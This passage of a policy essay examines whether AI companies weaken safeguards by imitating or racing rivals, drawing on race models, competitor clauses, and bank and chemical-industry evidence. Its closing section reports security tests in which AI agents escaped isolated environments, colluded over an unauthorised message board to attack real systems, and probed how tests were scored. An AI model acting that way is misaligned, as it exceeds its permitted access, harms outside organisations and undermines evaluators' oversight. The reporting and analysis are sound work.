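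The reasons for the change would still be unclear. In a cascade, staff would revise their estimates because they thought the rival knew something they didn't. In reputational herding, their private estimates could stay the same while the recommendation changed, and they would discuss how the company would look if it alone got this wrong. If competition was the cause, the estimates might also stay the same, but the records would be about lost customers, costs or delays.

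Undisclosed safeguards offer another way to test why companies copy each other. A company that copies others to protect its reputation has much less reason to copy an internal safeguard that it does not disclose. A company that copies because it trusts its rivals' judgement should copy such safeguards too, provided it can find out what its rivals did. If companies' published policies were much more alike than their undisclosed safeguards, this would suggest that they copy to protect their reputations, or that there is a gap between formal policy and daily practice of the kind Meyer and Rowan described.

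Such records are rarely public, and people may write them with a future lawsuit in mind. Companies could produce better evidence by recording their judgements before they see anyone else's. Banerjee showed that a large enough group can do better if it prevents the first few people from seeing what the others chose. Before a major release, for example, several companies could each give an auditor a sealed estimate of the same risk and the safeguard they would choose, then compare their answers. They could still change their minds, but the auditor would know which ones did, and the companies' original evidence would not be lost.

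## Models of competition and promises that depend on rivals

Competition for customers may lead a company to weaken its safeguards even if it learns nothing from its rivals and does not care how its reputation compares with theirs. If one company releases its models sooner by testing less, the others lose more customers for each week they spend testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this trade-off and notes that there is little evidence on how well the leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Researchers have therefore used mathematical models of races to show how competition could make several companies less careful at once and what might prevent it.

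### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

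Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ on average. But its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε if it wins, or ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

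s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

If µ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams each choose 1/5, so the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The teams all choose the same low level without copying one another, because they have the same incentives. If a new team enters, they all lower their safety level. To an outsider who looked only at the dates, this strategic response would resemble a reaction to a shared shock.

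Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this example:

| What each team knows | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

If capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and two teams that are nearly tied take almost no precautions.

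Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risk, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When skill matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but only 1.3% with five. Reducing enmity helps more reliably. In the example where nobody knows any capabilities, halving enmity removes the risk with two teams and cuts the risk from 80% to 60% with five.

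*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a similar situation. Players competed in a repeated race in which risky steps sped up their progress but added to their own risk. Falling behind led players to take more risky steps, which fits the prediction that weaker teams cut more corners. But each player's risky steps endangered only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the other companies and everyone else.

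### What one careful lab can achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Each lab therefore bears only part of the danger it creates but keeps the full benefit of arriving early, including a better chance of leading the market.

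Gan's main example follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, they finish in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6%. If two labs raced instead of three, the probability would be 53%, and with four or five it would be 81%.

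Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the competition until the labs in the model chose to spend 50%, so these numbers are not forecasts. If the racing risk is 25% instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, so the benefit of coordination does not depend on assuming 75%.

In Gan's model, if only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if everyone followed it, which partly supports Anthropic's case against pausing alone, but the lone lab still makes the world safer. Gan assumes that all labs are equally dangerous at the same speed, while Anthropic fears that careless developers would take the lead and that it would lose its ability to do safety research.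 The disagreement is mostly about how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would overtake it.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk less than one might expect. If every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, development becomes less dangerous, so the labs race faster. The risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace. Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

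### How the threat of a race can prevent one

In the models so far, companies choose once and cannot react to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop AI at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

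The outcome depends on how high this risk is. If it is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, a firm in the lead does better by slowing down, at least briefly, even if its rival never does. In between, there are two stable outcomes: both firms race, or both hold back. Both firms prefer the second, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. The restraint lasts because each firm expects that if it resumes racing, the other will too.

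The paper's formulas show how much restraint depends on detection. In one example, with a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, each firm's payoff is 0.400 if both hold back forever and 0.345 if both race forever. A firm that races while its rival never notices gets 0.417, so it has an incentive to cheat. If the rival notices at once and races too, the firm gets only 0.345. Restraint can therefore survive if firms discover each other's progress quickly enough, but becomes harder to sustain the longer they can hide their most capable models.

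This need not contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because teams in their model choose only once. Those teams can use knowledge of their rivals only to decide how many corners to cut, while firms that keep adjusting can also use it to check that others are still holding back.

A promise that depends on rivals can make everyone more careful. If a company promises to hold back only while its competitor does, the competitor would lose the benefit of that restraint by racing. An unconditional promise does not create this incentive, because the competitor keeps the benefit even if it races. But the model behind this result has only two firms, which agree on how far safety knowledge has progressed. The leader must also accept losing its lead, since a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up.

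### Commitments with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether developers would do better to make formal agreements. In its model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Safe development is slower and more expensive, but unsafe development may lead to a disaster in which the developer loses all its winnings. Before the race, the two can agree to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept.

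| Strategy | Willing to commit? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Safe partner | Yes | Safe if the other also commits, otherwise unsafe |
| Punisher | Yes | The same, but also punishes a partner that cheats |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |

Developers tend to imitate each other by switching to strategies that have earned more. This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy what others seem to believe.

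When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. Below 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and open risk-takers dominate. Above 78%, each developer does better by being safe anyway. Between these levels, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but each developer is tempted not to be. Voluntary commitments help most in this middle range, particularly in its lower part, where punishers become the most common type. A punisher is safe only with partners that also commit, so an open risk-taker gains no advantage over it. It also slows down any partner that breaks its commitment.

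The 33% figure is so high because the model counts only the developers' earnings and ignores harm to everyone else, so it should not reassure anyone about catastrophic risks. If the model included that harm, safe development would be better for society at much lower levels of risk. The results about commitments are more useful than this figure.

Those results depend heavily on sanctions. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, but weaker penalties produce less safety. AI companies have no obvious way to slow down a rival that breaks its word. Some signatories of the Seoul commitments never published a framework, and the others could not penalise them. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation, which would require outsiders to know when a company has cheated. Regulators could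 also impose penalties, but the American state laws allow a company to change its framework openly.

### Four rules for responding to rivals

The effect of a competitor clause depends on how far it lets a company lower its safeguards. Suppose five companies all have safeguards of strength 10, on an invented scale, and one changes its safeguards. The other four follow the same rule, and lower their safeguards as far as it allows when a rival's are weaker. The table shows how strong the four companies' safeguards end up.

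| Rule for the other four | One company falls to 4 | One company falls to 2 | One company rises to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the weakest | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Stay one step above the weakest | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Never go below a fixed minimum of 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Match stronger rivals if the cost is similar | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Staying one step above the weakest rival protects little more than matching it. OpenAI's clause resembles this rule but adds the important condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's old clause set no lower limit. Its current policy combines a fixed minimum for protection against chemical and biological weapons with a promise to try to match better safeguards of similar cost.

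That combination is sensible because matching stronger rivals cannot by itself prevent a decline. If all five companies fell to 6 together, no company would remain at 10 for the others to match. A fixed minimum would limit the fall, although a company can usually rewrite its own minimum.

A temporary lapse by one company could also have a lasting effect. In their clauses, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to restore its safeguards if the weaker rival later improved. If the company that fell to 4 went back to 10, the others could stay at 4 or 5 unless another rule required them to go back up too.

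### Whether a lone safeguard is worth keeping

Companies with a competitor clause can point out that the weakest company has a strength of 4 whichever rule the others follow. If attackers can use that company's model instead, the other four gain little by staying at 10.

The argument fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose five companies have equally many users, and each causes one serious accident a year at strength 10 and one more for every point below that. If one company falls to 4 and the rest stay at 10, there are 11 accidents a year. The total rises to 19 if the other four fall to 8, to 31 if they fall to 5, and to 35 if they match the weakest. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out most of this increase, but only if OpenAI estimates the risk correctly.

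Even for deliberate misuse, attackers may not switch to the weakest company's model. They may choose a famous model over a more capable one, or lack the computing power and skill to run a model whose weights they have to download. The argument also requires that attackers gain nothing from combining two models, which Williams and colleagues think is the least likely of its conditions to hold. If models escaped human control, they might exchange code and strategies.

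A company also has to judge correctly whether a rival's model is as dangerous as its own, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each, and its errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. Companies find even their own models hard to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, it had not established that the model had passed the threshold that required them. Rivals' models are harder to judge because companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do.

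Such errors get worse when a company compares itself with the weakest of several rivals. Suppose that all five companies are at 10, but each estimate of a rival is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. About 94% of the time, a company will then think that at least one of its four rivals is at 8. If its rule is to match the weakest, it will lower its own safeguards although nobody else has lowered theirs, and its rivals will then have a real reason to follow. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" the facts is a partial defence, but a company may adopt a strict standard of proof and then fail to meet it.

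The decline can also be gradual. If each change raises the total risk by 5% of its current level, five companies that each make three changes will more than double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). A limit measured from a fixed starting point would prevent this. If companies agreed to keep the total no more than 20% above its original level, the fourth change would break the limit. But somebody would have to estimate the total risk, which is much harder than estimating the effect of a single change.

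Other industries rarely accept this kind of comparison with competitors. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more people. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but some courts would hold all five liable. A court might likewise hold AI companies liable if each excused its weak safeguards by pointing to the others.

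### Promises that nobody would keep

The best defence of conditional promises is that unconditional ones may be worse. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Karnofsky (2026) says he does not believe any frontier AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he thinks pretending otherwise does harm. Under the old policy he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the next thresholds, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

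A promise that a company would probably break can still be useful. Suppose a company would keep an unconditional promise to pause in 20% of the cases where it applied. Suppose it would always keep a conditional promise, but rivals would meet the condition in only 10% of those cases. The unconditional promise would produce twice as many pauses, though it would mislead people in the other 80% of cases and might distort the company's tests. Karnofsky's case is therefore strongest if a company would almost never keep an unconditional promise.

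OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a company may accept a short delay even if its rivals don't. OpenAI paused some work on Astra without waiting for them to do the same, although it released the model within a month and had a breach of its own to deal with. Karnofsky is probably right to doubt that any company would accept a delay of a year.

It also matters how likely rivals are to meet the condition. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence that all those at the frontier are careful. If there were four competitors at the frontier, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, all four would be careful only 41% of the time. Anthropic would have strong evidence that they were even less often. Karnofsky does not think that every company would hold back if the others did, because some of those just behind the frontier would treat a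 rival's pause as an opportunity. If that is right, the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe is unlikely to arise without a regulator.

Karnofsky also answers the worry that Anthropic encouraged a race to the bottom by dropping its promise first. He thinks waiting until the promise became inconvenient would have sent a worse signal, by teaching other companies that such commitments get dropped once they start to matter. He hopes other companies will adopt similar policies, but accepts that nothing in the text would force them to do it well. He relies on outsiders to compare the companies' risk reports and roadmaps and press the weaker companies to improve.

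It is better for a company to be open about what it will do than to make a promise it expects to break, but it can be just as open about stricter promises it can keep. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because a public goal made many departments cooperate on a difficult but achievable task. That goal did not depend on any rival. GovAI suggested other unconditional steps that would burden Anthropic relatively little, such as requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability level. Companies could keep such promises even if their competitors became less careful, and use conditional promises only for measures too burdensome to take alone.

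## Evidence from bank lending and the chemical industry

AI companies have had safety frameworks for little more than three years, too short a record to test models of herding and competition properly. Banks and chemical companies have longer records. Banks have wide discretion over how carefully they check borrowers, and many of the largest American chemical companies have belonged to a voluntary safety programme since 1989. Researchers can compare hundreds of firms or cities and measure the bad loans, toxic emissions and accidents that followed.

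### Why bankers might loosen credit together

A bank should lend whenever it expects a loan to be worth more than it costs, whatever other banks are doing. Yet banks seem to change their standards with the state of the economy. To explain this, Rajan (1994) argued in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* that managers care about how they look in the short term, so each sets credit policy partly by watching other banks.

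*Portfolio and financing adjustments for US banks* sets out the two assumptions the theory needs. A bank must be able to make its earnings temporarily look better than they are, for example by continuing to fund a project it knows will lose money. Investors must also care more about a manager's ability in normal times than in a recession, when they expect every manager to do badly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all managers are able. In normal times, able managers make serious losses 10% of the time and the others 50% of the time. In a recession, the figures are 80% and 90%. Investors who believe the bank's accounts would then judge its manager as follows:

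| | Chance that the manager is able, if the bank reports no serious loss | Chance if it reports one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 64% | 17% |
| Recession | 67% | 47% |

In normal times, admitting a loss badly damages a manager's reputation, so banks keep lending to borrowers they should cut off. Once several banks have admitted losses, investors conclude that times are bad, and the remaining managers can admit theirs with much less harm to their reputations. They then write off bad loans and tighten credit at about the same time. In this form of reputational herding, managers mainly copy the timing of each other's admissions. An AI company that found a weakness in its safeguards might likewise wait to disclose it until a rival had admitted to one.

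Rajan found that evidence from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s was consistent with his theory. But banks there had other reasons to change their lending at the same time. According to *Banking Problems in the Northeast*, a history by the US deposit insurer, the region's economy and property market boomed until 1988. Construction loans at New England's commercial banks more than quadrupled during the property boom. Then growth in military spending slowed, the Boston computer industry declined and Wall Street firms made cuts. In *Crunching the Recovery*, Peek and Rosengren blamed the later shortage of credit on the banks' property losses and on closer regulatory scrutiny of their capital, which absorbs losses. Both would make banks lend less even if no manager cared about reputation.

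The region's banks also differed more than herding might suggest. *Problem Loans at New England Banks, 1989 to 1992* (1998) reports that bad loans exceeded 10% of all loans at some banks and stayed below 1% at others, although the same property collapse hit them all. The study attributes much of the difference to managers' deliberate choices about how much risk to take and how much capital to hold, so even a severe shock left them room to choose. New England provides good evidence of a shared shock, but it cannot isolate the effect of reputation.

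### Mortgage standards before the 2008 crisis

*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) compares many local markets, using more than 50 million mortgage applications from 387 US metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. The data are available because American law requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report the outcome of each application. Over the study period, the share of new mortgages from subprime lenders, which specialise in riskier borrowers, rose from 9% to 20%.

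The study measured lending standards mainly by the share of applications that lenders rejected. On average, subprime lenders rejected half of applications and prime lenders rejected 18%. Subprime lenders became less strict where applications grew faster. The estimates imply that a doubling of applications lowered their rejection rate by about 2 percentage points, after accounting for local incomes, unemployment, house prices and other conditions. In larger markets, the drop was between 4 and 5 points. Late payments later rose more sharply in the areas where credit had grown faster.

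The researchers report a 4-point effect for a typical difference in the number of applications, but that difference means about three and a half times as many applications. The effect is 2 points per doubling, which is real but modest when lenders reject half of all applicants.

Prime lenders did not loosen their standards as applications grew. They rejected slightly more people, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in who was applying. The researchers did this by predicting later rejections from how lenders had treated different kinds of applicants in 2000. Subprime lenders in growing markets still rejected fewer people than predicted. However, the data did not include credit scores, so some new applicants may have been safer than they looked.

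Existing subprime lenders also rejected a smaller share of applications where newcomers had more of the local subprime market. If newcomers' share was 10 percentage points higher, the rejection rate was about 1.5 points lower. The equivalent effect among prime lenders was only about 0.2 points. Newcomers could borrow at 2.7%, against 2.9% for existing lenders, so they could afford to take customers away. The researchers also checked whether newcomers had chosen places with unusual rejection rates, and found almost no relationship.

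This design is good at separating local growth and competition from national conditions because it removes anything that affected the whole country equally in a given year, such as a cut in interest rates. For the same reason, it cannot measure how closely lenders across the country moved together. It also cannot easily distinguish competition from imitation, although the newcomers' cheaper funding makes competition the more likely explanation.

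The finding about newcomers also seems less secure than the one about growth. The abstract of the published version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), emphasises rising demand for loans and does not mention newcomers. It also says that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income.

Rising demand can loosen standards across an industry even if no firm imitates another. Banks check applicants partly because other banks have already rejected some of them. Suppose 40% of people rejected by another bank will default, compared with 10% of new borrowers, and a bank breaks even when 20% default. If half of its applicants are other banks' rejects, 25% would default if it lent to everyone, so it has to check them. If a boom brings in enough new borrowers to reduce the share of rejects to a fifth,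 only 16% would default, and the bank can profit by lending to everyone. Every bank then has the same reason to stop checking. The researchers consider their subprime results consistent with such theories.

In the lending example, a bank that stops checking applicants while its rivals remain strict attracts the people those rivals reject and bears the losses when they default, which also discourages laxity. The bank has less reason to stay strict if it can pass those losses on. Subprime lenders rejected fewer applications in areas where lenders sold a larger share of their mortgages within a year. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the rejection rate was about 1.2 points lower up to 2003 and 2.3 points lower from 2004.

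### When failing together brings a rescue

The prospect of a government rescue can also encourage banks to take the same risks as one another. In a 2007 working paper for the Bank of England, Acharya and Yorulmazer described this as a "too-many-to-fail" problem. A healthy bank can buy one that fails, but when many fail at once, too few healthy buyers remain, and the government does better to rescue some or all of the failed banks.

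Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. If their investments are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. If they make the same investments, each is still 10% likely to fail, but the chance that both fail together rises to 10%. Each bank also gives up its 9% chance of surviving alone and buying the other cheaply. Matching the other bank's investments is worthwhile if being rescued after a joint failure is worth more to a bank's owners than that purchase. Small banks are less able to buy a failed rival, and Acharya and Yorulmazer found that they have a stronger incentive to match.

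A government could remove banks' incentive to take similar risks by promising never to rescue them as a group, but banks would have little reason to believe it, because once many had failed, keeping the promise would do more damage than breaking it. In October 2008, for example, the US government approved $700 billion to support its financial system. That shows why banks might expect a rescue, but not that they had taken similar risks to get one. The model isolates this incentive in theory, but in real data, the same pattern of lending could come from competition or a property boom.

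### A chemical safety programme without penalties

The chemical industry is a closer parallel to AI safety frameworks, because its companies wrote their own standards. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, and that other industries had based similar programmes on it.

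The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes called for continuing reductions in waste, but each company set its own target and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law restricts how competitors may punish one another.

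*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members improved faster or more slowly than other companies. They might improve faster because they shared good methods and put pressure on the worst performers, or more slowly because membership made them look responsible and reduced outside pressure. The study used yearly reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

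Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members on average. When King and Lenox looked at how companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies had joined or left. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped members improve faster.

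The industry as a whole did much better, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After the programme began, yearly reductions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies that had not joined. If so, it may have reduced pollution in a way that comparing members with non-members would miss.

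Both groups faced the same economy and national laws, so the comparison largely rules out shared conditions as an explanation. But the comparison alone cannot show that the lack of penalties was to blame, because no members belonged to a stricter version of the programme.

### Later studies of pollution, accidents and certification

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubted that King and Lenox had dealt adequately with companies' reasons for joining. They also distrusted the reported changes in output that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

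They tried to predict membership from pressures on a company's other plants. If New Jersey's rules forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining would cost Dow less, but the rules would not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. This method works only if Dow does not apply the lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana. An early draft found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, and increases of 7% to 9% by some measures. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all plants, so the increase offset almost four years of progress.

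The same researchers found that the programme worked much better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of only 0.66. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

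One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident can injure a company's own workers and stop its production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies have more reason to use good advice when they benefit from it themselves. If the same is true in AI, voluntary commitments should work better against the theft of a company's models than against dangers that mostly affect outsiders.

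In 2002, the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete it by the end of 2007. Researchers could then compare how members changed after the requirement with how non-members changed over the same years, which tests more directly whether weak enforcement had been the problem.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

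Vidovic and colleagues explained in a 2013 draft that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing its goals, not whether it met a particular limit on emissions. The failure of this kind of audit does not show that stricter enforcement would fail. Some members may also have prepared for certification between 2002 and 2005, which would make its later effect look smaller. The association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard. The two most systematic studies of that standard found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others did.

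By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. A voluntary programme adds little to practices that the law already requires of everyone, and the law may soon require parts of the AI frameworks too.

The programme continues, and nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The association also reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, it is unclear how much of the reduction the programme caused.

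### How far AI companies resemble them

Responsible Care and the early frontier safety frameworks have similar weaknesses. Companies set their own targets, assess themselves and face few penalties. Illinois will require audits, but evidence from the chemical industry suggests they will achieve little if they check only whether a company has followed procedures it wrote itself.

King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 chemical firms, of which 130 were members in 1990, whereas only about a dozen AI companies have frameworks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt such programmes at about the same time, which makes the effects hard to measure. The Seoul deadline had much the same result among AI companies. The AI companies without frameworks also differ from those with them in size, country and the power of their models, so they make a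 poor comparison group.

The lack of loss data is a greater obstacle. Suppose that each of ten AI companies has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that better safeguards would halve that chance. The chance of no catastrophe over ten years would be 37% without the better safeguards and 61% with them. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards worked. King and Lenox faced a milder form of this problem. Serious accidents were too rare to study, so they studied routine emissions instead. Researchers could similarly count security breaches or successful attempts to get around an AI model's safeguards, but companies would have to report them consistently, and it is unclear how well such events predict a catastrophe.

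The theory of rescues applies least well to AI companies, because they have no comparable history of governments rescuing them after several failed together, and so have much less reason to expect a rescue. They could still hope to share the blame. King and Lenox note that chemical companies could point to their membership after an accident as proof that they had followed accepted practice. But this incentive is different from a rescue, and nobody has measured it for AI companies.

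The evidence on competition applies better to AI, since AI companies can also lose customers to less careful newcomers. They may have less reason to be careful than banks, which bear at least some of the losses on bad loans. If a lax AI company attracts people whom its rivals have refused to help, other people will bear most of the harm. Researchers could test the effect of competition by checking whether companies loosened safeguards more for products that faced a new rival than for products that did not. They would need information about individual products' safeguards, which companies' frameworks rarely describe.

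Having few companies can also help. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which by one detailed account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had even fewer members than Responsible Care, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could punish those that misbehaved. The institute twice gave that regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. There are also few AI companies, but they compete fiercely and, outside the European Union, face no regulator with comparable power.

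## Military contracts, security incidents and calls to slow down

Three recent episodes in the AI industry itself provide smaller tests. From 2024, the US military, a powerful customer, wanted fewer limits on how it could use AI models. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies broke into real computer systems during security tests. On a single day that September, the leaders of four companies publicly favoured slower development.

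### Fewer limits on military use

Companies limit military use through their usage policies, the rules for what customers may do with a model, rather than through their frontier safety frameworks. Four companies relaxed these limits over about thirteen months, according to their policies and announcements.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops its general ban on military uses, but keeps a ban on developing or using weapons |
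| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Drops a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance |

OpenAI moved first, but little suggests that the others copied it. Meta acted three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama, and Google cited global competition for leadership in AI. A new government cannot explain the pattern either, because three of the four changes came before the presidential election of 5 November 2024.

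In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The simplest explanation for why all four took military work is that they wanted the same customer. Competition probably added to the pressure, because a company that refused would lose more once its rivals had accepted.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write terms permitting "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. xAI accepted such terms for classified work. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give them up.

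The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks that night. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Anthropic did not give way, although it faced the same customer, demand and competitors as xAI and OpenAI, so pressure from the customer alone was not enough to make a company comply. It helped that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most 1.5% of its annual revenue of about $14 billion. The supply-chain label, however, threatened much more of its business.

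The refusal did little to limit what the Pentagon could do, since it had another supplier within hours. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses. But the terms it published allowed all lawful purposes and restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen that limit by changing its own policy. After criticism, OpenAI added stronger wording on the surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". People probably judged OpenAI's deal by Anthropic's two exceptions, so a company that holds out alone may still have some influence on its rivals.

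Shared pressure from one customer best fits the changes of 2024 and early 2025, while OpenAI's quick agreement in February 2026 looks like a strategic response to an opening that a rival had left. Anthropic's conduct that week also shows why a company should not be classed as simply strict or lax. It published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the old promise to hold back unsafe models, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon.

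### Break-ins during security tests

To measure a model's hacking ability, companies let it attack practice systems that should have no connection to the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking such a test broke into Hugging Face instead. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

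Other companies soon reported incidents too. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

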